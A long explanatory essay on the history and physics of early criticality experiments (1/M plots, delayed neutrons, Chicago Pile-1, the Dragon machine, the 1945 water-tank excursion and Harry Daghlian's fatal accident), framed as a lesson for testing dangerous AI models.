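# Criticality experiments, the Daghlian and Slotin accidents, and the testing of dangerous AI models

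## How physicists measure the approach to a critical mass

A criticality experiment measures how much plutonium or enriched uranium will just sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In 1945 and 1946, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, brought pieces of the material together by hand. Two of them, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation after setting off stronger chain reactions than they intended. The laboratory then began running its experiments by remote control and under written rules. This history is relevant to people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, because the surest way to learn whether a model can do something harmful may be to let it try. In 2026, some tests of this kind caused the sort of harm they were meant to measure.

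### Fission chains and the multiplication factor

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus may split, or fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron can split another nucleus, escape from the material, or be absorbed without causing fission.

Physicists express the balance between these outcomes as the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons produce 900, then 810, and the chain dies out. If k is 1.1, they produce 1,100, then 1,210, and the number keeps growing. At k = 1 the population holds steady and the system is critical. A critical system can run steadily at a fraction of a watt. The danger comes from going above critical, and depends on how far above the system goes.

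The critical mass is the amount of material that just reaches k = 1 in a given shape and given surroundings, so plutonium has no single critical mass. A compact lump keeps more of its neutrons because they originate throughout its volume but escape through its surface, and a sphere keeps the most. The same metal rolled into a thin sheet would leak most of its neutrons and come nowhere near critical. Factories that handle uranium in solution use narrow pipes for this reason, a precaution that *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists under the name "favorable geometry".

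Surroundings change the critical mass too. A reflector is any material around the core that scatters escaping neutrons back into it. A good one reduces the critical mass to a little less than half that of a bare core, according to Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Water acts as a reflector when it surrounds the core, and if it gets between the pieces, its hydrogen also slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to cause fission. The human body is mostly water, so a person who leans over an assembly or puts a hand beside it raises its k slightly. An assembly can therefore go critical without anyone adding plutonium or uranium to it.

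### The reciprocal multiplication plot

Experimenters can't observe k directly, so they put a steady source of neutrons in the assembly and count how many come out.

Take one neutron from the source. It gives rise, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, k³ in the one after that. The total, including the first neutron, is the neutron multiplication, M:

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

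Multiplying both sides by k gives kM = k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves M − kM = 1, and so

M = 1/(1 − k).

The sum has a limit only while k is below 1. When k is above 1, each term is larger than the last, and the neutron population grows for as long as k stays above 1.

The assembly multiplies the source by 2 at k = 0.5 (M = 2), by 10 at k = 0.9, and by 100 at k = 0.99. Close to critical, each halving of the remaining distance to k = 1 doubles the count. In a worked problem from *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, increasing k by half a percent, from 0.9901 to 0.9950, raises the count from 42 to 83 per second.

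This makes the raw count a poor warning. It rises slowly through most of the experiment and then steeply near the end, and it is hard to judge by eye where the curve will become infinite. Experimenters therefore plot 1/M. Since 1/M equals 1 − k, it reaches zero where the system becomes critical, and a line falling to zero is easy to extend with a ruler. The experimenter does not need to know how strong the source is. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* explains that a reference count taken at the start can stand in for the source strength, so that 1/M is roughly the starting count divided by the present one.

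Here is an invented example. An experimenter has a neutron source, a counter and a supply of identical blocks of fissile material.

| Blocks in place (invented) | Counts per minute | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 167 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 250 | 0.40 |

Each ten blocks lower 1/M by 0.20. The line through the points reaches zero at 50 blocks, the predicted critical point, and the experimenter knows this with 20 blocks still on the bench. The counts alone have risen by 25, then 42, then 83, which looks like fast but manageable growth.

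*Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos paper from 2000, says that real plots are usually curved, and that the direction of the bend determines whether the error is a safe one. If the curve starts steep and flattens out, a straight line through the early points reaches zero too soon, so the experimenter slows down early. If the curve starts shallow and steepens, the line reaches zero too late, so the system goes critical before the experimenter expects it to.

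The paper attributes part of the bending to the position of the source neutrons. The same number of neutrons contributes differently to the multiplication in different places, so equal blocks added one after another can have unequal effects. The count may also be misleading. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, a history of the wartime measurements, that the method assumes the strength of the source, the efficiency of the detector and the detector's view of the assembly all stay constant. If a new layer of material partly hides the counter, the count comes out too low and the critical point looks further off than it is.

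A training exercise in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* shows how large the unsafe error can be. An operator counts neutrons while withdrawing control rods from a reactor. The count is 50 a second at the start and 55 after two inches. A line through the inverses of those two counts reaches zero at 22 inches, which is the predicted critical point. By 12 inches the count has reached 500, and a line through the inverses of the later counts reaches zero at about 13 inches. An operator who trusted the first line and pulled the rods to 15 inches would have gone well past critical while believing it was still seven inches away.

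The usual protection is to add material in small steps, redraw the line after each one, and never take a step that goes most of the way to the predicted crossing. This method depends on accurate counters. In October 1958, at the Boris Kidrich Institute in Vinca, Yugoslavia, experimenters were raising the level of heavy water in a tank of uranium rods, hoping to stay just below critical. After the last step, two of their three counters levelled off, as counters do when a system is safely subcritical. The third behaved erratically, and they disconnected it. Five to eight minutes later, one of them smelled ozone. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the two trusted counters had saturated, showing their highest possible reading while the power kept rising. The six people present received between 205 and 433 rem (an older unit of radiation dose, of which several hundred to the whole body are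 often fatal), and one of them died.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, no person or machine could react fast enough to control a reactor. In bare metal, a neutron generation can be as short as a hundred-millionth of a second. With k at only 1.001, the neutron population would nearly triple every ten millionths of a second.

A small fraction of neutrons that arrive late prevents this. Some fission fragments are unstable and release a neutron only when they decay. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* puts the share of these delayed neutrons at 0.65% for uranium-235 and 0.21% for plutonium-239. DOE's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* sorts them into six groups, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to 56 seconds. In uranium-235, they lengthen the average neutron generation to nearly a tenth of a second.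 At the same k of 1.001, the population then takes something like a minute to nearly triple, which leaves time to read a dial and push in a control rod.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only while the chain needs them to keep going. Once k is high enough for the immediate (prompt) neutrons to sustain the reaction alone, the material is prompt critical. This happens at a k of about 1.0065 in uranium-235 and about 1.002 in plutonium-239.

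Reactivity is how far a system is from critical, and physicists measure it in dollars. One dollar is the gap between critical and prompt critical, and a cent is a hundredth of that. The unit is convenient because it shows how close a system is to the point where control is lost, whatever the fuel. At 10 cents the power rises slowly, at 90 cents it rises fast, and at 101 cents it rises too fast for a person to react. Measured in k, a dollar is less than a third as large for plutonium as for uranium, so a much smaller slip of the hand or the reflector can take a plutonium system from critical to prompt critical.

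### Why the bursts stop by themselves

An excursion is an accidental burst of fission above the critical point. In metal it ends quickly because fission heats the metal, which then expands. With the atoms further apart, more neutrons escape and k falls. In solutions, expansion and tiny gas bubbles have the same effect.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe a simple model in which the loss of reactivity is proportional to the energy released. Suppose a uranium assembly suddenly goes five cents above prompt critical. Power rises sharply, the metal heats, and reactivity drops to about five cents below prompt critical. By their formula, this spike is about a ten-thousandth of a second wide in bare metal. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, which is too slow to escape the spike. But the assembly is still 95 cents above ordinary critical when the spike ends, and it keeps producing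 power at a lower level. Pulling it apart at once cuts that second phase short, which can matter a great deal to everyone else in the room.

A burst of 10¹⁶ fissions, the order of magnitude of the early Los Alamos accidents, releases only about enough heat to bring a litre of cold water to the boil. Nothing in a hand-stacked assembly stops the material from expanding, so the reaction shuts down after a tiny fraction of the fuel has split, and there is no nuclear explosion. But neutrons and gamma rays escape during the burst and can give a fatal dose to a person standing at arm's length, even though the assembly is left warm and undamaged.

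Water can make an excursion more destructive by causing a steam explosion. In January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho, apparently pulled the central control rod out by hand as fast as he could. Heat and steam ended the excursion, but the explosion that followed, which was not nuclear, lifted the whole reactor vessel about nine feet and killed all three men there.

### Chicago Pile-1

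Los Alamos took its method of approaching a critical mass from Chicago. In the autumn of 1942, a group under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a racquets court beneath the stands of the university's athletic field. The reactor was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, and the uranium served as its own neutron source because a few of its nuclei split spontaneously.

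Every night the builders left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and every morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. Because the pile was growing, Fermi divided the square of its effective radius by the count instead of plotting a plain 1/M. This ratio would stay constant if the pile's material could only just reach k = 1 at infinite size, but with better material it falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54.

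Fermi's curve bent in the safe direction, so extending it as a straight line predicted the critical point a little early. A line through his figures for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero, the critical point, at about layer 49. A line through layers 45 and 51 reaches it at layer 54, and the last two readings before the end put it at 56, so the forecasts improved as the pile grew. The builders stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size. Well before that, they had begun keeping strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, in slots through the pile. Any one strip was enough to hold the pile below critical. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical.

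On 2 December 1942 Fermi's group took out all the strips but one and withdrew the last in stages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reconstructs the day from interviews with participants. After the first withdrawal, Fermi pointed to the level on the recorder chart where he expected the trace to flatten, and a few minutes later it did. The trace should level off below critical because each position of the strip gives a finite M, and the count settles at the matching level. The group repeated the step several times, and Fermi predicted every movement correctly. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because its trip point was set too low, and Fermi called a break for lunch.

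At 3:25 in the afternoon, before the last withdrawal took effect, Fermi told the physicist Arthur Compton that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb", and it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, roughly nine cents of reactivity above critical, and the intensity doubled about every minute. The pile reached about half a watt. Accounts differ on how the run ended. According to the interviews, Fermi called for the emergency rod, but according to his own report, the automatic safety device shut the pile down.

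The physicists improvised several precautions for Chicago Pile-1. Besides the automatic rods, they had a weighted emergency rod on a rope, which a man stood ready to cut with an axe. Three others waited on a platform above the pile to flood it with cadmium solution. Slotin is on the list of those present. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose the race to build superhuman AI, argue that Fermi's understanding kept Chicago safe and that nobody understands AI nearly so well.

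### Why calculation was not enough

Counting neutrons made up for the limits of Fermi's understanding. Before construction, his group had estimated the critical size from smaller test piles. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official account released in 1945, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, because the multiplication factors derived from the test piles were too low. The designers had been cautious about whether the pile would work, so they overestimated the height it needed. This error was dangerous because a crew that followed the drawings without cadmium or counters would have passed the critical point with a quarter of the height still to stack.

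Physicists at Los Alamos started with less reliable data. A calculated critical mass depends on how readily neutrons cause fission, how many new neutrons each fission yields, and how far neutrons travel between collisions. Chadwick reports that the uncertainties in such data often exceeded 25 to 50% at the start of the project. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, had estimated the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 at 0.6 kilograms, while the true figure is about 46 kilograms. They had assumed that fast neutrons cause fission about eight times as readily as they actually do.

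Three years of measurement on tiny samples brought most of the uncertainties down to 5 or 10%. The errors still compounded, and by the spring of 1945 the calculated critical mass was 66 kilograms, 43% too high. Laboratory estimates from 1943 had been about as close, but by luck, because one input was too high, another was too low, and the errors cancelled. An experimenter who relied on the 1945 figure would have expected a 60-kilogram sphere to be safely subcritical, when it would have been far above prompt critical.

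The reciprocal plot did much better with the same material. Hutchinson and colleagues extrapolated from multiplication measurements made in 1944 and 1945 on uranium spheres, none of which came near critical when bare. They got a critical mass of 50.8 kilograms, about 9% above the modern value. They also found that the forecasts from the smallest spheres scattered widely and that the scatter shrank as the spheres grew. At low multiplication, a small error in the count greatly changes the predicted critical mass, so the forecast becomes trustworthy only as the assembly gets close to criticality, which the experimenter wants to avoid reaching by surprise.

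Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos in 1943, told the new staff that in the end "the critical masses will have to be determined by actual test". There was nothing to test until uranium spheres began to arrive in late 1944. The first measurable plutonium sphere, 0.9 inches across, arrived in about March 1945. Its multiplication was 1.197, which corresponds to a k of about 0.16. Predicting the critical mass more accurately required putting more plutonium together.

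## The Dragon experiment and other hand-built assemblies of 1945

Los Alamos did its first large critical experiments with enriched uranium, which arrived before plutonium. Group G-1 did much of this work under Otto Frisch, whose 1940 estimate of the critical mass had been far off. *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (Paxton, 1978) places the work at the Omega Laboratory, which Frisch remembered as a makeshift building at the bottom of a canyon.

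The bomb's designers needed to know how much uranium made a critical mass inside different reflectors. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, asked to be told immediately if an experiment seriously changed the estimated critical mass.

Frisch did not expect to get a critical amount of uranium metal for experiments, because the military would want to use it as soon as it existed. In a 1969 speech that Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) reprint in *Critical Assemblies*, he explained that the first shipments were instead made into uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. Chemists pressed it with a plastic binder into small cubes. The hydrogen reduced the amount needed to go critical. The cubes were useless for a bomb, but the theorists could calculate the critical size of a stack of them and check their calculation against the experiment.

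### Stacking cubes by hand

An experimenter built up the cubes inside a shell of reflector bricks, read the counters, plotted 1/M and added more cubes. Frisch called it "a joy to build little skyscrapers". With beryllium oxide as the reflector, the group predicted a critical mass of 5.9 kilograms, close to the 6.5 kilograms that Hutchinson and colleagues get from a modern simulation. The predictions for tungsten carbide, iron and natural uranium reflectors also came within about 12% of the modern figures.

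Some assemblies had a mechanism that brought the parts together and would scram (shut down rapidly) if the neutron count passed a set limit. The group built others by hand with no safety features, and people stayed in the room for all of these hydride experiments. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), the physicist Robert Wilson recalled a brush with death while helping one of the group stack hydride cubes without the elaborate safety devices then common at cyclotrons.

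The laboratory's health group did not supervise these experiments. Wellerstein (2015), *Here be dragons*, quotes the project's secret official history, which describes the group as responsible only for making sure that the men knew the dangers. According to the history, the experiments seemed so safe when done properly that "they lead to a feeling of overconfidence on the part of the experimenter". John Coster-Mullen interviewed some of the experimenters when they were in their seventies and eighties. In a comment on Wellerstein's essay, he recounts that when too many visitors crowded in, an experimenter would quietly move a hand towards the assembly until the counter's clicks rose to a hum, and then suggest that everyone might want to leave.

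### A slug falling through a hole

Frisch also wanted to see a chain reaction that ran on prompt neutrons alone, as a bomb's does. In theory, a nucleus split almost instantly when a neutron struck it, but the electronics of the time were too slow to confirm that this happened fast enough for a bomb. He compared his curiosity to that of an explorer who has climbed a volcano and wants to go one step nearer the crater without falling in.

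In October 1944 Frisch proposed leaving a hole through the middle of a hydride stack and dropping the missing piece through it, so that the whole would be prompt critical for a few thousandths of a second. He was not at the meeting that considered the plan, but he heard that Fermi nodded and called it a nice experiment, and that the physicist Richard Feynman chuckled and said it was like "tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon". The machine became known as the Dragon, and people later used Feynman's phrase for other experiments close to criticality.

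*Experiments with the Dragon Machine* (Malenfant, 2005) reprints the report that Frisch wrote in September 1945. The apparatus looked like a small oil derrick, with the hydride stack on a steel table near the bottom. The slug, a steel box of hydride 14 inches long, fell between four metal guides, through the stack and into a close-fitting box where trapped air braked it. The stack was subcritical without the slug, and gravity reliably carried the slug both in and out.

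In drop number 73, the slug moved at about 7 metres a second and travelled 7.8 centimetres while the assembly was above prompt critical, which took 11 thousandths of a second. A neutron generation in the hydride lasted about 1.6 millionths of a second, so some 6,800 generations passed in that time. Counting only prompt neutrons, k averaged about 1.00185, so the neutron population grew by a factor of roughly 1.00185 to the power of 6,800, or nearly 300,000. The burst totalled 2 × 10¹¹ fissions and warmed the hydride by less than a thousandth of a degree.

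The experimenters depended on the slug's speed to limit the reaction. At half the speed, there would have been twice as many neutron generations, and the neutron population would have grown by a factor of 300,000 squared, or about 90 billion, unless heat stopped the reaction first. If the slug had stuck, only heat could have ended the reaction.

In a talk also called *Experiments with the Dragon Machine*, Malenfant (2021) says that heating ended the Dragon's bursts in general. That can't be right for a drop like number 73, which hardly warmed the material. The slug was about 4 centimetres past the position of greatest reactivity when the burst peaked, and its departure should have ended prompt criticality at that point. Kimpland and colleagues simulated the same drop and also found that the slug's motion ended the burst. Godiva, a later Los Alamos burst machine, did rely on heat to end its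 bursts.

### How the group prepared for each drop

Part of the stack sat in a hinged "safety box" that compressed air pushed up into place. When the box was down, the assembly could not react even with the slug at its centre. An electromagnet held the slug at the top of the guides, with a latch beneath it in case the power failed. If an operator tried to raise the box before the latch was in, the magnet released the slug, which fell through harmlessly well before the box could rise. To release the slug on purpose, the operator had to hold down a button marked HWG, for "Here We Go", then withdraw the latch and let go of the button.

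Each session began with dummy drops with the safety box down, to check that the slug was falling at the right speed. The group found that moving the slug sideways within its guides changed k by about 0.1%, enough to greatly alter the size of a burst, so they tilted the whole tower by a degree and a half to make the slug always slide down the same side.

They still had to decide how reactive to make the stack. They could not measure this directly, because a stack set up for a burst would have blown up in a fraction of a second if the slug had been held still at its centre. Instead, they took readings at lower reactivity and extrapolated, much as an experimenter extends a line of 1/M. Then they dropped the slug repeatedly, pulling out a neutron absorber a little further each time, until the first bursts appeared. Frisch's report dates these to the early hours of 20 January 1945, while McLaughlin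 and colleagues give 18 January.

During a drop the operators were about 40 feet away, behind five feet of concrete and earth. Frisch estimated that a stuck slug would cause an explosion equal to that of a few ounces of high explosive. He thought the control room would protect the operators from the radiation, but that they would be wise to leave before the radioactive fumes spread.

### What the bursts measured

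Frisch wrote that the aim was more to show that a chain reaction on prompt neutrons existed, and to watch for anything unexpected, than to measure any particular quantity. The drops produced such a reaction. In one of the strongest, the hydride warmed by 6°C, mostly within three thousandths of a second, and power peaked at about 20,000 kilowatts.

The group also calculated the time between neutron generations in three ways. The shape of the burst gave 1.3 millionths of a second, its size gave 1.6, and a separate experiment on the timing of neutrons gave 1.5. Frisch pointed out that this agreement could not rule out an error in the assumed share of delayed neutrons, because all three calculations used the same share and an error in it would have shifted the results together.

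The sizes of individual bursts were much harder to predict. Under identical settings, the weakest burst in one series was about a fifth the size of the strongest. Each burst grew from very few neutrons, so chance events at the start strongly affected its final size. For a big burst, the group therefore preferred to begin with more neutrons instead of raising k. They dropped the slug once or twice beforehand and used the delayed neutrons from those bursts to start the next one.

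### The burst of 11 February 1945

At the start of February the group had to hand back about two thirds of its hydride, which the chemists wanted to turn into metal for a bomb. The group diluted the remaining 5.4 kilograms with polyethylene. The extra hydrogen and carbon made each neutron generation last more than ten times as long, and the bursts became steadier. The experimenters used the bursts to study delayed neutrons and gamma rays, and gradually increased their size.

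On 11 February a burst of about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions heated the cubes until they blistered and swelled. The assembly expanded by an eighth of an inch and lost so much reactivity that it could produce no more bursts. Hutchinson and colleagues note that the event does not quite fit the definition of a criticality accident, since the experimenters meant to go above prompt critical. Specialists now usually count it as the first such accident because the burst was larger than expected and damaged the material.

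It is not clear whether anyone received a dose. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes two excessively large Dragon bursts, in which some observers reported the slug expanding and sticking in the hole. It puts the participants' exposures at less than 25 rep. The rep is an old unit of absorbed dose, about equal to the rad and, unlike the rem, not weighted for biological effect. Malenfant's slides for a later talk, *Criticality Safety*, give the figure as 25 rep and report no long-term effects. McLaughlin and colleagues, however, state that nobody received any radiation in the February burst.

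Frisch's report mentions neither a stuck slug nor an exposure. Malenfant's 1996 account also describes the slug running down a piano wire after an operator released it with a lanyard, whereas Frisch, writing a few months after the event, described guides, a magnet and a button. Malenfant's dose figures may come from participants' memories or from lost records, but they are weaker evidence than the rest of the story. Even if they are right, 25 rep is far below a fatal dose.

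### The water-tank accident of June 1945

Four months later, three people received larger doses in an experiment that was supposed to stay below critical. McLaughlin and colleagues date it to 6 June, while Hayes (1956), in *A Summary of Accidents and Incidents Involving Radiation in Atomic Energy Activities*, gives 4 June. The experiment was meant to find the critical mass of enriched uranium surrounded by hydrogen-rich material. Wellerstein connects it with the safety question of what would happen if a uranium bomb fell into the sea.

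The experimenters stacked 35.4 kilograms of uranium metal, in half-inch cubes and slightly longer blocks, into a rough sphere inside a six-inch polyethylene box. They stood the box on a stool in a steel tank and put a neutron source on top. They monitored the neutron count with two detectors as they let water into the tank. The supervisor was absent when they began.

One of the operators said afterwards that they raised the water past the source with the supply valve nearly fully open. The count went up slightly, as it had when they put the source alone under water, so they were not alarmed. A few seconds later it began to climb very fast. The supervisor came back at that moment, walked to within three feet of the tank and saw a blue glow around the box. The assembly had no scram, and the two operators were hurrying to close the supply valve and open the drain, which were at least 15 feet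 apart.

The box was not watertight, and water had probably seeped between the cubes and raised k. McLaughlin and colleagues report rough calculations for the same mass of uranium under water. With water filling thin gaps between the pieces, k was 1.018 to 1.024, and the water in the gaps accounted for 0.02 to 0.04 of that. Without it, k would have been between 0.98 and just under 1. The experimenters had believed this run would not reach criticality, and they might have been right, by a small margin, if the inside of the box had stayed dry.

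The reaction lasted five to ten seconds and produced 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, enough to heat the metal by about 200°C. Water boiling between the cubes interrupted it. Hayes estimates that water seeped back in and restarted it, for three cycles in all, until the level in the tank had fallen far enough. Two people received about 66 rep each and the third received 7.4. Doctors kept them in hospital for observation and found no significant injury, although, according to the official history, one man "lost a little of the hair on his head". The laboratory was using the uranium again three days later.

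Hayes harshly criticizes the design and found no sign that "any nuclear safety considerations whatever entered into the planning". Only the size of the supply valve limited how fast the water rose, and the operators had no way to dump it quickly or add a neutron absorber. The water inside the box also lagged behind the water in the tank. Each count therefore reflected only the water that had already reached the uranium, and closing the valve could not stop more from seeping in.

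### A planned crossing and an unplanned one

The Dragon was meant to do something much more dangerous than the water-tank experiment, but the water tank released five or six times as much energy as the Dragon's largest burst, with a man standing three feet away. Frisch's group knew that every successful drop would go above prompt critical, so they had to decide beforehand how the reaction would end and where people would be. The water-tank group expected to stop short of the critical point. They relied on two operators and a pair of valves to end the reaction, and made almost no provision for being wrong about where that point was.

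They lacked simple precautions. A narrower inlet would have given them more time, and a large drain that opened automatically at a set neutron count would have spared them the run between valves. Some of the hydride assemblies in Frisch's group already had a similar automatic shutdown.

The Dragon's automatic shutdown also had limits. Gravity fixed how long each burst lasted, provided that the slug kept moving, but the experimenters chose how reactive to make the stack and how many neutrons to start with. They kept making the bursts larger until one damaged the assembly. They also had to take static readings before any drop, with the power sometimes doubling every two seconds. Frisch considered anything faster increasingly dangerous.

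According to Hutchinson and colleagues, nobody at the time regarded either the February burst or the June excursion as a criticality accident. The laboratory kept assembling critical masses by hand that summer. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who had both worked on the Dragon, continued with these experiments.

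## The Daghlian accident of 21 August 1945

By August 1945 Los Alamos had enough plutonium to run critical experiments with a complete bomb core. On the night of 21 August, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist in Frisch's group, was surrounding a core with heavy bricks when he dropped one onto it. The burst of radiation that followed gave him a fatal dose.

Daghlian had helped take the plutonium core to the site of Trinity, the first nuclear test, and was there for the explosion on 16 July, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Harry Daghlian*. Malenfant, in his slides on the early accidents, describes him as an experienced researcher who knew the danger and was repeating work he had done before.

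The core was a nickel-plated plutonium sphere in two halves, weighing 6.2 kilograms and measuring about 9 centimetres across. The laboratory had made it for a third atomic bomb, but Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, so the core stayed at Los Alamos for experiments. The same sphere fatally irradiated Slotin nine months later and became known as the demon core. The laboratory melted it down in the summer of 1946 and reused the plutonium.

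On its own, the sphere lost too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Daghlian was building a reflector around it from 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks to bring it to the critical point. Hutchinson and colleagues describe tungsten carbide blocks 2⅛ inches square and 4¼ inches long in the laboratory's uranium experiments. A block of that size would weigh about as much as one of Daghlian's bricks, so his probably came from the same stock.

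### The last brick

The fullest account of the evening is in *What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979). Louis Hempelmann headed the laboratory's health group during the war and helped write the original accident report.

Two similar experiments with the bricks had gone well earlier that day. A third, with five bricks on each side, was scheduled for the next morning, but Daghlian returned alone after dinner and began it at 9:55 p.m. The only other person in the room was a military guard, who sat at a desk 10 to 12 feet away with his back to the stack, reading a newspaper.

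Daghlian finished four layers and most of a fifth. He was moving the final brick over the top when he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. With that brick in place, the reflector would have weighed 236 kilograms, or about 54 bricks. The brick was already reflecting neutrons while he held it, so the count was climbing before he set it down.

Daghlian started to pull the brick away, but it slipped out of his hand and landed on the centre of the stack, which took the assembly above prompt critical. A blue glow, caused by radiation ionising the air, lit up the guard's newspaper. Daghlian pushed the brick off with his right hand and began taking the stack apart.

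The guard saw the flash but not what caused it, so the details must have come mainly from Daghlian, who lived for more than three weeks after the accident. McLaughlin and colleagues, Hayes, and Hempelmann and colleagues describe his hand movement slightly differently, but all agree that the counter reading came before the brick fell.

The measurement had therefore worked, because Daghlian knew in time that the last brick was too much. But to act on that knowledge, he had to carry the heavy brick away by hand from directly above the core. If he lost his grip, the brick would fall into the position that the measurement had just shown to be unsafe.

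The brick also added a lot of reactivity at once, more than a dollar, because the stack was subcritical without it and above prompt critical with it. Using smaller pieces near the end would have made a slip less dangerous. Raising the last piece from below would have been safer still, because a dropped piece would then fall away from the core. Frisch's group already had equipment that worked this way. In some of the hydride experiments, compressed air lifted the uranium and the lower half of the reflector into the upper half.

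Hutchinson and colleagues ask readers to judge the early accidents against the pressures of 1945, when thousands of troops were dying every day and nobody could calculate criticality accurately. This is a fair defence of the experiments done that spring, but it explains much less about Daghlian's decision to work that night, because Japan had announced its surrender six days earlier and the experiment could have waited until morning.

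### Stopping the reaction

The excursion produced about 10¹⁶ fissions. No instrument recorded how the power rose and fell, but McLaughlin and colleagues calculated how long various amounts of reactivity would take to produce that many fissions. If the brick raised the assembly no more than 15 cents above prompt critical, the parts must have stayed together for several seconds.

If the reaction did last that long, much of the energy came after the first spike, and pushing the brick off limited the dose to both men. The nickel plating on the core did not rupture.

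It is less clear whether he needed to do anything more, because removing the brick should have returned the stack to its earlier, subcritical state. Yet Daghlian estimated that he stayed near it for at least ten minutes. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948), which also covers the 1945 accident, states that dismantling the stack added heavily to the beta and gamma dose to his hands and arms. It suggests that he might have lived if he had moved away from the core sooner. It also warns that people may suffer vertigo immediately after a heavy dose and be unable to act rationally.

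In another version, Daghlian failed to knock the brick away and had to remove part of the stack to end the reaction. In that case, some of the extra exposure was unavoidable. Hempelmann's account is probably more reliable because he took part in the original investigation.

Accounts also disagree about how much of the stack Daghlian took apart. In his 1996 paper, Malenfant describes him carefully unstacking everything and returning the material to storage, which made a reliable reconstruction impossible, but Hempelmann and colleagues show a mock-up of a partly dismantled stack as he left it. Either way, nobody could examine the arrangement that had gone critical, which is one reason its reactivity is known only roughly.

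### The dose and the rerun of 2 October

Neither man was wearing a film badge, the usual way to record a person's exposure. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory notes that the badges were far from the assembly in both this accident and Slotin's. Investigators had to work out the doses afterwards.

Researchers estimated the men's neutron doses from their blood. A neutron that strikes ordinary sodium can turn it into radioactive sodium-24, which has a half-life of about 15 hours. The more neutrons pass through a body, the more radioactive the sodium in its blood becomes. Researchers measured this radioactivity and compared it with results from models of the human body exposed to neutrons. To calculate the gamma-ray doses, they estimated how strong the radiation had been at each distance and how long each man had stayed there.

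McLaughlin and colleagues report that the laboratory also repeated the experiment on 2 October 1945, deliberately running an assembly above critical to determine the dose from the August accident. The rerun reached only about 60 cents above critical, so its power rose more slowly than in the accident. It produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, a little over half as many as the accident. The slower rerun could still be used to determine the dose, because the neutron dose at a given distance depends mainly on how many fissions occur and how much material lies in the way.

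Even after the rerun, the laboratory still called its dose calculations tentative in 1948, because it had no data relating the radioactivity in a person's blood to the number of fast neutrons that had struck the body. It estimated that Daghlian had received 96 rad from neutrons and 110 rad from gamma rays. The neutron estimate rose to 200 rad after physicists measured the energies of the escaping neutrons more accurately. Later revisions raised the gamma estimate to 487 rad, lowered it to 200, and returned it to 110 in 1978.

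McLaughlin and colleagues give Daghlian's dose as 510 rem. This agrees with the 1978 figures of 200 rad of neutrons and 110 of gamma rays if each rad of neutrons counts as two rem (2 × 200 + 110 = 510). They give the guard's dose as about 50 rem, but the same conversion yields only 16 rem from the figures in Hempelmann and colleagues, which are 8 rad of neutrons and 0.1 of gamma rays. The guard's dose is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, though both figures are far below a fatal dose.

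Even if Daghlian had avoided all the gamma radiation, the neutrons alone would have given him about 400 rem, which is often fatal. Leaving at once would have improved his chances of surviving but would not have made him safe.

The dose to Daghlian's hands was much larger and much less certain. Hempelmann and colleagues estimated that the blue glow delivered between 3,000 and 40,000 rad to the hands of Daghlian and Slotin. They say the range is based on guesses about how long the hands were in the glow.

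### Illness and death

Daghlian reached the hospital about half an hour after the accident. He complained of numbness and tingling, and his hands were already swollen. They later blistered badly. He had the form of acute radiation sickness that destroys the bone marrow, so the body can no longer replace its blood cells. He eventually fell into a coma and died on 15 September.

Daghlian died 25 days after the accident. McLaughlin and colleagues say 28 days, and Hutchinson and colleagues repeat that figure, but it does not fit the dates. Hayes and Hempelmann both say 24, possibly because they counted only full days, since the accident happened late in the evening.

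The guard had no immediate symptoms and stayed in good health for 28 years. He died of leukaemia in 1978, aged 62. Hempelmann and colleagues think that radiation probably contributed, but one of the guard's brothers had also died of leukaemia, and the effect of radiation can't be distinguished from a possible family predisposition in a single case.

### The rules before and after the accident

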